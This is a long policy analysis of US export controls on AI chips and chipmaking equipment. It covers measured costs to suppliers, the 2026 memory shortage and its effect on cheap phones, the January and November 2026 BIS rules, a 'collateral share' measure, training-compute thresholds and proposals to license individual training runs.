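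Losses are hard to find in China's chip industry as a whole. Bonnet and colleagues report that China's share of world chip production rose by up to 18 percentage points during 2023, probably because fabs the government had funded years earlier began operating. Chinese exports of the controlled types of chip fell by about 18% relative to similar products, which suggests that domestic buyers took the extra output. These figures count all chips together, so there could still be a severe shortage of the most advanced ones, and they don't measure how the controls affected China's total supply of compute.

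### Nvidia and the H200

Nvidia, the company named most often in the AI chip rules, shows no sign of a financial crisis. It reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter to October 2026, up from $57.0 billion a year earlier. That quarter's revenue exceeds ITIF's estimate of what all American chipmakers together would lose in a year without China.

Nvidia did this with few sales to Chinese data centres. It assumed no revenue from selling them computing hardware when it forecast $130 billion for the following quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of its filing with the American financial regulator. BIS had agreed ten months earlier to consider licences for the H200. The forecast shows that Nvidia was not counting on any more orders soon, but not how many H200s Chinese buyers had already received.

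The new policy limits shipments to China to 50% of domestic sales, according to Tech Policy Press. The Constitution would not allow an explicit export tax, but the 25% tariff on H200s that pass through the United States for testing is close to the one in Funke and Wende's model. If Chinese companies bought H200s in large numbers, the US government would collect revenue that it would not get from a ban.

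Nvidia could have lost revenue from the controls even though it grew. The loss is the difference between what it earned and what it would have earned if it could also have sold freely to China, which nobody can observe. While TSMC's capacity limits the number of accelerators, adding Chinese buyers would have raised Nvidia's prices more than the number of chips it sold, so the lost revenue would be smaller than the value of the cancelled Chinese orders. This would not hold in a slump, when capacity isn't the limit.

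Nvidia's experience is consistent with the losses that Crosignani and colleagues found. American data centres bought the accelerators that China could not, but they had no use for components designed for a Huawei phone. Whether a supplier can replace its Chinese customers seems to depend mostly on whether other buyers want the same product.

### Forecasts and outcomes, group by group

The table compares the two forecasts with the measurements. Neither the complete break that ITIF assumed nor any of the bans that Funke and Wende assumed happened in exactly that form, so it is fairer to test the direction of each forecast than its size.

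| Group | Forecast | Measured so far |
|---|---|---|
| American chip companies | Lower sales in both models | Suppliers of listed firms lost 8.6% of revenue, while Nvidia's total revenue doubled in a year |
| American equipment makers | None | No significant fall in exports to China, but a smaller market share |
| Equipment makers elsewhere | None | Exports to China up 66% |
| Chipmakers elsewhere | Gains if the United States acts alone | No significant average change, and a 26% fall for Taiwan |
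| Chinese chip buyers | GDP down 0.3% to 1.1% in one model, no loss in the other | Listed firms' revenue down 58% |
| Chinese makers of lower-grade chips | Gains in both models | Higher output, lower exports |
| Final consumers | Cheaper chips for American manufacturers | One small study, with mixed results |

Both models correctly predicted that American suppliers would lose sales, which was easy to predict because a ban on selling to a customer almost always has that effect. Funke and Wende made a harder prediction, that Chinese makers of lower-grade chips would earn more revenue in total but less from exports. Bonnet and colleagues found roughly this pattern for Chinese chips in general, although Chinese subsidies could have produced it without any controls.

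The clearest error is ITIF's forecast that Taiwanese firms would gain $14.1 billion from a complete break, since Taiwan's chip exports to China fell even under much milder controls. ITIF's scenario excludes the foreign direct product rule, which makes it a poor guide to American policy. The rule acts like an extra link in the production network, connecting an American toolmaker to a Taiwanese fab's Chinese customers. No input–output table records this link, so a forecaster would have to find such links in the regulations and add them.

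South Korea's chip exports did not change significantly, although ITIF had forecast that it would gain the most, and Japan's chip exports fell. Bonnet and colleagues cite earlier research that found that Japanese exports of high-end chips to China fell after BIS added Huawei to its Entity List. The outcome for chips looks more like Funke and Wende's scenario in which allies join the ban, while the outcome for equipment looks more like the one in which the United States acts alone.

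Neither model includes chipmaking equipment. Funke and Wende's chipmakers do not buy lithography machines, and ITIF counts only chip sales, so neither forecast covered the largest change that Bonnet and colleagues measured. This supports using production network models, which can include toolmakers as a separate industry upstream of the fabs. But an ordinary network model would probably have predicted lower equipment sales, because a chip industry that loses customers or inputs orders fewer machines. It would have needed to include stockpiling and Chinese subsidies to predict the increase.

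No one has confirmed the size of the effects in any of these forecasts. The smallest ban Funke and Wende model covers half of American chip varieties, while actual American chip exports to China fell by about a fifth. Scaling their result down in proportion gives a loss of roughly 0.1% of Chinese GDP, which is too small to detect among the economy's many other changes. The 58% fall in listed firms' revenue cannot confirm the forecasts either, because unlisted rivals may have won many of the same customers.

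There is even less evidence about final consumers. Grzana (2025), in *Are U.S. export controls an effective policy for innovation?*, used American price data and found that the controls lowered the prices people paid for electronics but raised the price of imported chips. She concludes that the US government bears most of the cost. Cheaper electronics would fit Funke and Wende's forecast, but more expensive imported chips would not. The end of the pandemic chip shortage may explain part of both changes. None of these studies measures what consumers in China or in third countries paid.

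It is also unknown whether American AI companies gained or lost. They probably benefited when Nvidia reassigned its Chinese production slots to them, and Funke and Wende's model would also predict lower prices for them. But Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, rose from 73.4% to 74.8% in the year to October 2026, so it does not seem to have been discounting unwanted chips. Prices might have been even higher if Chinese companies had been bidding for the same accelerators.

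### The case for bearing the costs

Supporters of the controls do not generally deny that they are expensive. *Back & Forth 5*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), replies to Marco Macchiavelli, one of Crosignani's co-authors. It accepts that controls reduce American sales and profits but argues that the relevant measure is how American firms stand relative to their competitors. On this view, losing a sale to Huawei matters less than helping China develop products that later displace American ones around the world. In *AI and the American Dream*, Feith (2026) told a Senate committee that controls are important for preserving America's technological and economic position as well as its security.

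Crosignani and colleagues cite a model by Liu, Rotemberg and Traiberman in which selling chips to a rival also transfers technology to it. Broad chip restrictions could then make the United States better off overall, even though its chipmakers lose customers. The measured costs are modest by the standards of the current AI boom. The $130 billion fall in suppliers' market value about equals six months of Nvidia's profit, though mostly other companies lost that value.

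The argument in *Back & Forth 5* holds only if controls also stop foreign competitors from supplying China. For equipment, that condition was clearly not met before August 2024. American firms lost market share while Chinese fabs bought record numbers of machines from Europe and Japan, which is close to the outcome CSIS considers most dangerous. The condition held much better for advanced chips made in Taiwan, so the same evidence supports the controls on accelerators more than unilateral controls on equipment.

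Opponents of the controls can also point to their effect on research. ITIF worries that American firms will have less money for research, and the Chinese studies suggest that listed firms do more of it. Bonnet and colleagues cite a study that found both effects, with more innovation at targeted Chinese companies and less at their American suppliers. If this continued for long enough, the controls would weaken the lead they are meant to protect. So far, a shortage of research money has not been a problem for Nvidia, whose operating expenses rose by 57% in a year, but it may well be one for smaller suppliers that have lost revenue and found no new customers.

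The disagreement is partly about what to count. Crosignani and colleagues measured private losses and did not try to value national security, while supporters of controls rarely quantify the security benefits they expect. Whether a loss of $130 billion is justified depends on how far the controls delay Chinese AI and what that delay is worth, and no study of suppliers' accounts can settle either question.

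Some supporters of strict controls would shift the cost from shareholders and employees to taxpayers. An article in Lawfare proposes tax credits for the industries that lose sales, both to protect their research and to give them less reason to lobby against the rules. The government would need to determine which firms lost business because of the controls. A credit based on past sales to China would pay Nvidia for orders it has already replaced, while one based on falling revenue would also pay firms that lost customers for other reasons.

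## What happens when AI chips and ordinary electronics share factories

Phone makers and AI chip companies compete for limited capacity in memory plants, fabrication lines and packaging. When AI companies order more memory, phone makers get less of it or pay more. An export control that reduces AI orders could have the opposite effect. This link does not appear in an input–output table, which records trade, because phone makers neither buy accelerators nor sell anything to the companies that make them.

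Models that start from a lost input leave out the gain to one customer of a shared factory when another stops buying. In Elliott and Jackson's short-run calculation, a shock can only reduce deliveries, so this gain never appears. Baqaee and Farhi's model could capture it because prices are flexible, but only if memory plants had their own row in the input-output table and a fixed capacity.

The link between AI chips and ordinary electronics is much stronger at some stages of production than at others. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 AI took about 12% of advanced logic dies by value and more than 90% of advanced packaging. Gangwar (2026) reports in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more* that the market research firm IDC estimates about half of memory capacity is committed to AI. If an export control removed a fifth of AI orders at each stage and no other AI company wanted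 the capacity, other buyers could get just under 3% more advanced logic and 20% more memory. The freed packaging lines would mostly stand idle, because few products outside AI need them.

### How high-bandwidth memory displaces ordinary memory

The dies in high-bandwidth memory (HBM) are a form of DRAM, the working memory in phones, laptops and cars. HBM and ordinary DRAM start on the same production lines, but HBM needs far more silicon for the same amount of data because its stacked dies need extra room for vertical wiring and one bad die can spoil the whole stack. According to Micron's *Fiscal Q1 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025), each bit of HBM takes the place of three bits of DDR5, the standard memory for new computers, and the ratio rises with each generation of HBM. By mid-2026 the company put the ratio at more than three to one, as Otto (2026) reports in *Micron*.

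If a plant moves 10 of its 100 wafers from ordinary memory to HBM, it loses 10% of its ordinary memory output and gains only a third of that amount in HBM. Total memory output falls even though the plant processes as many wafers as before. A single Nvidia processor could carry 384 gigabytes of HBM by 2027, according to CSIS's *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch*. The same silicon would make about 1,150 gigabytes of ordinary memory, enough for 96 high-end phones with 12 gigabytes each.

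Memory makers can't quickly increase supply for both AI chips and ordinary electronics. In December 2025, Micron expected the industry to ship about 20% more memory in 2026, but Micron still could not meet demand in any part of its market. The main obstacle was a lack of cleanrooms, the dust-free halls where chips are made, and Micron did not expect the first wafers from its new Idaho plant until mid-2027. The shortage extends beyond DRAM to flash memory, which stores files when the power is off, because AI data centres buy a lot of that too.

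### The 2026 memory shortage

IDC names demand from AI data centres as the main reason for the memory chip shortage. SEMI, the chip suppliers' trade association, took the same view in a July letter to four US cabinet members, *Demand-Driven Memory Chip Shortage and Recommended Federal Actions* (2026). Because no fire or earthquake caused the shortage, a disaster model would have had no damaged plant to start from.

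Memory prices rose by about 90% in the first quarter of 2026, according to CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems*. The table gives IDC's December 2026 forecast for products that use memory.

| | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Phone shipments | −14% | −12.6% |
| Average phone price | +28.7% | +16.5% |
| PC shipments | −13.9% | −11.2% |

Much of the 2026 fall in phone shipments has already happened. Third-quarter shipments were 22% lower than a year earlier, a record drop, according to IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026). The 2027 figures are much less certain. In February, IDC (2026) expected shipments to grow by 1.9% in 2027. It now expects no relief until the second half of 2028, partly because new memory capacity is likely to go to AI and servers first.

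### Who goes without

The entire expected fall in phone shipments is in phones under $200. IDC expects the industry to ship about 314 million fewer phones in 2027 than in 2025. Shipments of phones under $200 would fall by 353 million over that period, from 533 million to about 180 million, according to GeekRadar's *IDC cuts its 2027 forecast for sub-$200 phones by about 105 million* (2026). Shipments of more expensive phones would therefore rise slightly, though some of these are presumably models that used to cost less than $200.

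Higher memory prices affect cheap phones most because memory is a larger part of their price and their makers have thin margins. A $30 increase in the cost of memory is 20% of the price of a $150 phone but 3% of the price of a $1,000 one. Popal and Jeronimo (2026), two IDC analysts, already expected in February that phones under $100, a market of 171 million devices, would become permanently uneconomical.

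Phone shipments therefore fall by a larger percentage in poorer regions. In May, IDC (2026) forecast that shipments would fall by 23% in the Middle East and Africa in 2026 but by only 6.3% in North America, where most phones cost over $800. For 2027, IDC expects Android shipments to fall by 15.8% and iPhone shipments by 2.8%. Data centres have outbid the makers of cheap phones, much as Elliott and Jackson expected carmakers to outbid toymakers.

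The average price is a poor measure of what any one buyer pays. Suppose a shop sells five phones at $150 and five at $800, for an average of $475. If it can get only two of the cheap phones but still sells all five expensive ones, the average rises by 29% to $614, although no phone costs more. Actual prices are rising too, and IDC expects every major brand to charge 10% to 30% more. Buyers may also get less for the same price, since a phone that used to come with 12 gigabytes of working memory might now have 8, according to an IDC forecast that iTiger reposted as *IDC Forecasts 11.3% Drop in Global PC Shipments for 2026*.

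A forecast of lost revenue would miss most of this harm, because the phone industry's revenue is projected to grow. IDC's figures imply that buyers spent about $575 billion on phones in 2025 and will spend $650 billion in 2027 for a quarter fewer phones. Millions of people will go without a phone or keep an old one.

Memory makers benefit most clearly from the shortage. Micron's gross margin was 56.8% in the quarter to November 2025, and two quarters later it was forecasting 81%. The largest cloud companies also pay high prices, but their long contracts give them priority. CSIS expects smaller companies and universities to have less access to compute as a result. Carmakers find it as hard to switch from the parts they have approved as they did in 2021.

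### When a control frees capacity

Suppose the world can make 100 units of memory, and AI companies and ordinary electronics makers each use 50. An export control then removes 10 units of AI demand, for example by stopping sales of accelerators to one country. If other AI companies buy those 10 units, ordinary electronics makers still get 50.

If no other AI company wants the memory, ordinary users can have 60, or 20% more. The price has to fall until they are willing to buy that much. The elasticity of demand is the percentage change in the amount people buy when the price rises by 1%. If it is −0.5 at every price, then

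new price / old price = (60 / 50)^(1 / −0.5) = 1.2^(−2) ≈ 0.69

so the price falls by about 31%. The outcome between these extremes depends on how much of the freed memory other AI companies buy.

| Freed memory that other AI buyers take | Left for ordinary users | Change in price |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | −31% |
| Half | 55 | −17% |
| Nine-tenths | 51 | −4% |
| All | 50 | 0 |

The largest fall in the price of DRAM, 31%, depends on an assumed elasticity, and would be 17% if the elasticity were −1. Phone and laptop prices would fall by much less. CSIS reports that DRAM makes up at most 30% of the input costs of these products, so a 31% fall in its price would lower those costs by about 9% at most.

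In 2026 the market has resembled the case in the last row of the table. By December 2025, Micron had sold its entire 2026 supply of HBM under contracts that fixed prices and quantities. American companies had orders ready to fill the production slots freed by Nvidia's stalled H200 sales. The January 2026 rule on H200s makes exports depend on sufficient supply in the United States, which assumes that Chinese and American AI companies compete for the same capacity. A stricter ban would therefore probably not have benefited a phone buyer in Kenya.

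Ordinary users would gain more from an export control if AI demand slumped, because fewer AI companies would want the memory that the control freed. But the calculation assumes that memory makers keep their plants running at full capacity, and they might cut output to protect prices. *Think PC prices are bad now?* (Hunt, 2026) reports that IDC does not expect PC sales to rebound even if AI demand cools.

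### When a control shrinks capacity

Controls on chipmaking equipment can instead raise prices. If memory capacity falls from 100 to 90 and AI companies have contracts for 50, ordinary users are left with 40. With the same elasticity of −0.5, their price rises by 56%. If AI companies and ordinary users each lose a tenth of their supply, the price rises by 23%. In the first case, ordinary users spend 25% more in total on 20% less memory, so memory makers unaffected by the control would earn more.

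The MATCH Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in Congress in April 2026, could have this effect. It would ban sales to China of immersion lithography machines, the most advanced deep ultraviolet type, and of some etching tools. It would also restrict sales and servicing to all plants of five Chinese chipmakers, according to the sponsors' summary, Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act*. Two of the five make memory. CXMT is the world's fourth-largest DRAM maker, and YMTC makes flash memory. The United States would give allies 150 days to adopt matching controls before extending its foreign direct product rule, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*.

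The limits on servicing could reduce output at existing plants. The Next Web notes that lithography machines need regular maintenance to keep producing usable chips, so a ban on servicing would gradually reduce Chinese capacity. Negotiators have since softened this provision, so that companies such as ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines rather than face an outright ban, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*.

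Congress had not passed the bill by 8 December 2026. Its supporters want to attach it to the annual defence bill, and Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed that plan on 3 December. But Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, has said the bill is too broad and may have to wait until 2027, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). The Dutch trade minister planned to visit Washington that week to try to block the bill. The Dutch company ASML gets about a fifth of its revenue from China. Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden back the Dutch objections, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026).

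Supporters want the same defence bill to include the AI Overwatch Act, which would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months. With the act included, the bill could reduce both the demand for memory and the capacity to make it. For now, the act would do little to lower memory prices, because Nvidia already expects no revenue from China and other AI companies would buy any memory the ban freed.

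In *New Momentum, Old Problems*, CSIS warns that the Chinese memory makers CXMT and YMTC rely heavily on ASML's machines and that an abrupt cut-off would reduce their output during a shortage. Prices would rise for consumer devices and servers. Buyers who never use Chinese memory would also pay more, because Chinese phone makers would start bidding for Korean and American memory.

The immediate effect on DRAM would probably be modest. According to CSIS, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron together account for 95% of world supply, presumably of DRAM, which leaves at most 5% for CXMT. If CXMT stopped production completely and AI companies lost none of their supply, ordinary users in the worked case would have 45 units instead of 50, and the price would rise by about 23%. A complete stop is unlikely in the first months because the machines already in CXMT's plants would keep running for a while.

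The larger cost may come from the plants that CXMT and YMTC could not build or expand. Chinese toolmakers supply only about 1% of the country's lithography needs, so they could hardly fill the gap before 2028. ASML could try to sell its machines to other memory makers, but this would not help much while those companies lack cleanrooms for them.

The bill's sponsors argue that it would protect the American lead in AI and put American toolmakers on an equal footing with foreign ones. Trade data partly support the second argument, since Chinese companies bought far more equipment from Europe and Japan after the American controls began. The bill would also exempt plants in China that American or allied companies control, according to the Office of Senator Ricketts (2026), one of its sponsors. Samsung and SK Hynix both have plants there, so the exemption addresses the fear that the bill would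 disrupt their output, but not the warning about CXMT and YMTC.

Companies disagree about whether the world should rely on Chinese memory. Apple wants permission to use some of it in consumer products during the shortage. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron oppose opening the American market to Chinese memory makers and say that government intervention could distort the market. Both sides have money at stake, since Apple would pay less for memory and the other three would face more competition. The Pentagon lists CXMT and YMTC as companies linked to China's military, which is a separate reason for caution.

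## Whether a control can reach frontier training alone

The United States restricts chips and chipmaking machines largely to slow frontier training in China, but most buyers of these goods use them for something else. The collateral share, a measure defined for this reference, is the fraction of a control's damage that falls on those other uses:

collateral share = output lost outside the targeted activity / all output lost

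Suppose frontier training uses 10% of a country's accelerators, and an export control leaves the country with 80 accelerators instead of 100. If every use loses 20% of its accelerators, frontier training loses 2 and the other uses lose 18, so the collateral share is 90%. The share would be the same for a larger or smaller cut, as long as every use lost the same percentage.

Lost output is easier to count in computing capacity than in money because developers do not sell training runs. The measure leaves out gains, so when Nvidia moved its stalled Chinese production slots to American customers, it would count the capacity Chinese buyers lost even though the world as a whole lost none. A control can also have a high collateral share but do little total damage.

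In practice the cut would probably be uneven, because companies with too few accelerators choose which work to drop. Let f be the fraction of capacity that frontier training uses, and let r be the percentage cut to frontier training divided by the percentage cut to everything else. Then

collateral share = (1 − f) / (1 − f + r × f)

The table gives the results when f is 10%.

| r | Collateral share |
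|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 95% |
| 1 | 90% |
| 5 | 64% |
| 9 | 50% |
| 20 | 31% |

A government determined to stay at the frontier could tell its companies to protect training and cut other work first, which would push r towards zero. The control would then miss its target, and ordinary users would bear the whole loss. However, a frontier run needs thousands of accelerators wired together for weeks, while a company can run a finished model on small groups of older chips, so a shortage of new accelerators might hurt training more. But the collateral share would fall to half only if training's percentage loss were nine times that of other uses.

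The 10% is also an assumption, because developers seldom publish how they divide compute between training models and running them. The figure also depends on whether frontier training includes the many experiments developers carry out before a final run. If training and experiments together used 40% of accelerators, an even cut would have a collateral share of 60%.

### Equipment, memory and accelerators

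A control further upstream affects more kinds of customer. The next table still assumes that frontier training accounts for 10% of AI's use of each input, and that cuts fall evenly across customers. AI's shares of advanced logic and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) are 2025 estimates from Epoch AI, and its share of all memory is an estimate from IDC.

| What the control restricts | AI's share of use | Frontier training's share | Collateral share |
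|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment for advanced logic fabs | 12% | 1.2% | 99% |
| Equipment for memory plants | 50% | 5% | 95% |
| HBM | 90% | 9% | 91% |
| Accelerators | 100% | 10% | 90% |

These are shares of world markets, and Chinese plants may serve a very different mix of customers. The collateral share of an equipment control would probably be even higher if measured in money, at least in the short run, because a phone that doesn't get made is worth much more than the chips that would have gone into it.

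Moving the control from lithography machines to finished accelerators spares phone makers but lowers the collateral share only from 99% to 90%. Most of the remaining damage falls on other users of accelerators, such as hospitals that analyse scans or banks that run chatbots. To spare them, a control has to distinguish between uses of the same chip. The two main American rules of 2026 attempt this to different degrees.

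### The January 2026 rule

The January rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies two technical tests. The first concerns total processing performance (TPP), roughly the trillions of operations a chip can perform per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 16,000. The second concerns memory bandwidth, which is how fast data can move between the chip and its memory.

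BIS reviews an application to export a chip to China or Macau case by case if the chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X meet both conditions. Applications for chips that exceed either limit still face a presumption of denial.

Such tests could in principle separate training from running models. Training depends heavily on processing performance because it requires an enormous amount of arithmetic. Running a finished model depends more on bandwidth, because the chip spends much of its time fetching the model's parameters from memory. A rule aimed only at training could therefore limit processing performance and leave bandwidth unrestricted. The January rule limits both, so it also restricts the chips best suited to running large models. Even a limit on processing performance alone would separate the two uses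 imperfectly, because developers now train models partly by having them attempt many problems and rewarding good answers, which requires running the models extensively.

The exporter must also certify several things about supply and customers:

- The sale will not delay any order from a customer in the United States for use there, or divert foundry capacity that would otherwise serve such customers.
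- Total shipments of the product to China and Macau will be no more than half of those to American users.
- An independent laboratory in the United States will check the chips' performance before they leave the country, though it may test only a sample from each batch.
- The buyer will screen remote users and keep unauthorised ones out.

The supply conditions protect all American buyers, whatever they use the chips for, but not buyers in other countries. A German hospital's order, for example, could arrive late because the chips were legally sold to China instead. A forecast that covered only the United States and China would miss such delays.

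The rule also treats the same Chinese company differently depending on location. The company's application for H200s in Shanghai gets a case-by-case review, but one from its Singapore subsidiary faces a presumption of denial. Location may matter for enforcement, but it has little to do with whether the company trains frontier models.

BIS expected the January rule to add about 100 applications and 28.3 hours of paperwork a year. That is about 17 minutes per application, too little to cover much of the work of proving that no American order will be late.

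The January rule could reduce the damage to ordinary Chinese users compared with the near ban it replaced, but it would also make frontier training easier, because it loosens limits on a chip that can be used for both ordinary work and frontier training.

### The November 2026 rule

Before November 2026, Chinese companies could avoid these tests by renting accelerators abroad. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), traces this gap to a January 2009 opinion in which BIS concluded that its export rules did not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud. BIS confirmed that position in 2014.

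Under the November rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its accelerators will go to a data centre that provides a significant amount of compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The same applies if a company's ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those countries. BIS reviews applications case by case. According to Morrison Foerster, "significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total. That threshold equals about 571 accelerators at the January limit of 21,000 TPP per chip.

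Several provisions make the rule harder to avoid. Data centres count as one if they share resources and balance work across a network, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by spreading a customer's chips over several buildings. The rule also covers later changes of use. If a data centre in Thailand buys chips for local customers and then rents most of them to a Chinese developer, it needs a licence at that point. Data centres that already served such customers on 19 November have 90 days to get a licence, until 17 February 2027.

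The exemption for commercial recommender systems and the minimum size both lower the collateral share. Suppose Chinese companies rent 100 units of compute abroad, with 10 for frontier training, 20 for recommender systems, 30 in rentals below the minimum size and 40 for running other models on a large scale. An even cut to all rentals would have a collateral share of 90%. With the exemptions, the rule affects only 50 units, 10 of which are for frontier training, so the collateral share falls to 80%. The amounts are invented, but they suggest that even with fairly generous exemptions, a rule may still fall mostly on uses other than frontier training if companies mostly rent chips to run models.

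However, the rule also targets uses other than frontier training. The Bureau of Industry and Security refers to computing power for "training or running" advanced models, including ones that could support cyberattacks or weapons development. If all 40 units of large-scale running in the example counted as a target, the collateral share would be zero. A government can lower its collateral share on paper by counting more uses as targets, so comparisons between controls make sense only if the same uses count as targets in each.

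The rule's second part requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS thinks buyers there are more likely than usual to pass chips on. Companies with an American parent are exempt as long as their suppliers file reports, which are due monthly according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan 2026). A Malaysian bank that wants accelerators for its own use needs a licence even if it has no Chinese customers. An American cloud company in Malaysia can buy chips without this licence, but it would still need a licence to rent large amounts of compute to a Chinese company.

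This part probably has a higher collateral share than the first. Few local buyers in the five countries train frontier models, so when BIS delays or refuses a licence, the loss will usually fall on a buyer who does not train them. Some of these buyers will presumably rent from American cloud companies instead, which moves revenue from local data centres to American ones. The argument for requiring licences is that customs officers cannot tell an honest importer from a smuggler by looking at the chips.

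A third change affects chip designers. BIS presumes that certain advanced logic chips are AI chips for data centres unless the foundry or packager making them can show otherwise. The November rule leaves designers in the affected countries fewer ways to overcome this presumption. A designer of phone processors in Singapore might therefore have trouble getting its chips made, although it has no connection with AI training.

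BIS also warns that it may punish countries that tolerate evasion, for example with import restrictions. These could harm furniture or rubber glove exporters as easily as data centres, and no one has estimated their cost.

### Limits on the size of a training run

A training-compute threshold applies directly to any training run whose total operations exceed a set number. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and California's 2025 law on frontier models uses 10²⁶. These laws impose duties such as risk assessment and reporting but do not ban the training. A government could use the same measure to decide which runs need a licence.

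The November rule's limit on rented compute, 12,000,000 TPP, is much lower than these thresholds imply. At 16 bits per number, it corresponds to 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. Training uses only part of that capacity, say 40%, or 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. At that rate, a customer at the limit would need about 13 months to reach 10²⁵ operations and more than ten years to reach 10²⁶. Using 8-bit numbers could roughly halve these times.

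A developer would need about 43 times as much compute as the limit, or about 24,500 accelerators at the January ceiling, to finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. A rule aimed only at runs of that size could exempt a Chinese carmaker that rents 1,000 accelerators to develop driving software, but the November rule requires a licence for the carmaker's data centre.

BIS has reasons to set the limit lower. A few hundred accelerators are enough to run an advanced model for many users, or to adapt one that someone else trained. A high limit would also let a developer rent just under the permitted amount from each of several companies. A frontier training run split across those rentals would be slow unless fast networks connected the sites, but the developer could use the rentals for separate experiments.

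It is also unclear whether small customers' compute is counted together. Twenty Chinese tenants with 30 accelerators each would use 600 in total, which is over the limit for chips at the January ceiling, although none of them could train a frontier model. BIS describes the limit in terms of compute for "an entity", while Morrison Foerster describes it as applying to the data centre. The firm expects the threshold and how compute is added up to be major subjects of the public comments, which are due by 19 January 2027.

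Better algorithms weaken any fixed threshold. If the compute needed for a given result halves every year, then in three years a run of 1.25 × 10²⁵ operations will achieve what takes 10²⁶ today. Regulators could keep lowering the threshold, but that would catch more developers who are far from the frontier. Regulators would also have to guess the rate of progress, because developers keep many of their improvements secret.

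Another objection is that training is only part of what makes AI powerful. A developer can get better results from a finished model by using more compute on each answer or by running many copies at once. *Recursive Self-Denial*, by Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows Chinese policy, describes how laboratories use AI to write code and help build the next generation of models. If such work determines who leads, a company with enough compute for one large training run could still fall behind because it lacked the compute to run models. A control that precisely limited training would then restrict the wrong use of compute.

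Training runs are also harder to check than shipments. A customs officer can count boxes of accelerators, but an inspector who wants to count the operations in a run needs the developer's records and a way to confirm them. The developer might divide one run into stages and describe each as a separate model. These difficulties matter less for a company that accepts inspectors than for one in a country that keeps them out.

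The United States also restricted exports of certain models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, under the January 2025 Diffusion Rule, but the November rule removed that control. A control on weights could stop an American developer from sending a model abroad without restricting chip sales, but it would not stop a Chinese developer from training its own model.

### Checks by cloud companies

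Unlike chip suppliers, cloud companies know who pays the bill, how many accelerators a customer has reserved and for how long, and they can measure the traffic between the chips. A customer that books 20,000 connected accelerators for two months is probably training a large model, while one whose use rises at lunchtime and falls at night is probably running a service for the public. Cloud companies could in principle use this information to stop frontier training runs without disrupting customers such as hospitals and banks.

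The 2026 rules use only some of this information. The Bureau of Industry and Security's January rule requires applicants to list remote users who are based in, or have parent companies in, any of eight places, including China, Russia and Iran. The receiving facility must also control how its customers use its computing services to train and run models. The November rule requires data centres, foundries and exporters to investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect Chinese ownership.

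Such checks mostly establish who the customer is, which is easier than establishing what they use the compute for. But a Chinese developer can rent through an intermediary, and an honest data centre may have no way of knowing who the real customer is. On 23 November, the Commerce Department added seven South-East Asian entities to the Entity List, according to Rhodium Group. One was Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying American compute to Chinese customers.

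Customers can also hide signs of how they use chips. They can split a large job into smaller ones, and reinforcement learning can look much like inference. To be certain what a customer is running, a cloud company might have to inspect the customer's software and data, which a hospital would have good legal reasons to refuse. A check that avoids economic damage can therefore reduce privacy, and the collateral share doesn't include that loss.

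Private companies may also apply cruder tests than the law does. Before the November rule appeared, Nvidia reportedly told foreign cloud companies that at least 51% of their revenue had to come from outside China (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*). Revenue is easy to audit but is a poor guide to what customers do with the chips. A cloud company that earned 60% of its revenue from Chinese shopping sites would fail this test, while one that earned 45% from a Chinese frontier developer and the rest outside China would pass.

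*Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* (Morales, 2026) reports that after BIS issued the rule, Nvidia warned customers that serving Chinese clients could expose them to lawsuits. Some cloud companies may therefore turn away Chinese customers that the rule exempts, much as American suppliers dropped Chinese customers that BIS had never listed. The collateral share would then be higher than the exemptions suggest.

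### Permission for a single run

Licensing individual training runs would be the narrowest control. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, proposed something close to this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He opposes a general pause but wants the US government to be able to block risky training by frontier developers. He also proposes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one.

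If the government blocked one run, the immediate collateral share would be close to zero, because only frontier training would lose compute. Other users might gain, since a developer that had set aside 30 of its 100 units of compute for the run could use them to serve customers until it got permission. The later effects would be broader, because everyone who would have used the new model would have to wait for it or do without. It is debatable whether that counts as collateral damage, but a hospital that keeps using last year's model is better off than one that cannot get accelerators at all.

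The proposal also avoids some of the problems with thresholds. Evaluators inside a laboratory could look at what a model can do instead of relying only on a count of operations. They could notice when a developer uses one model to build another, which a limit on training compute would miss.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term usually means that an industry has shaped regulation to its own advantage. The concern is reasonable even if the proposal was made sincerely, because a large developer can more easily afford evaluators and legal delays than a small rival can. Its importance would depend on the threshold the government set. A power that applied only to a handful of the largest training runs would not burden a start-up that trains small models, though it could deter one that hoped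 to catch up.

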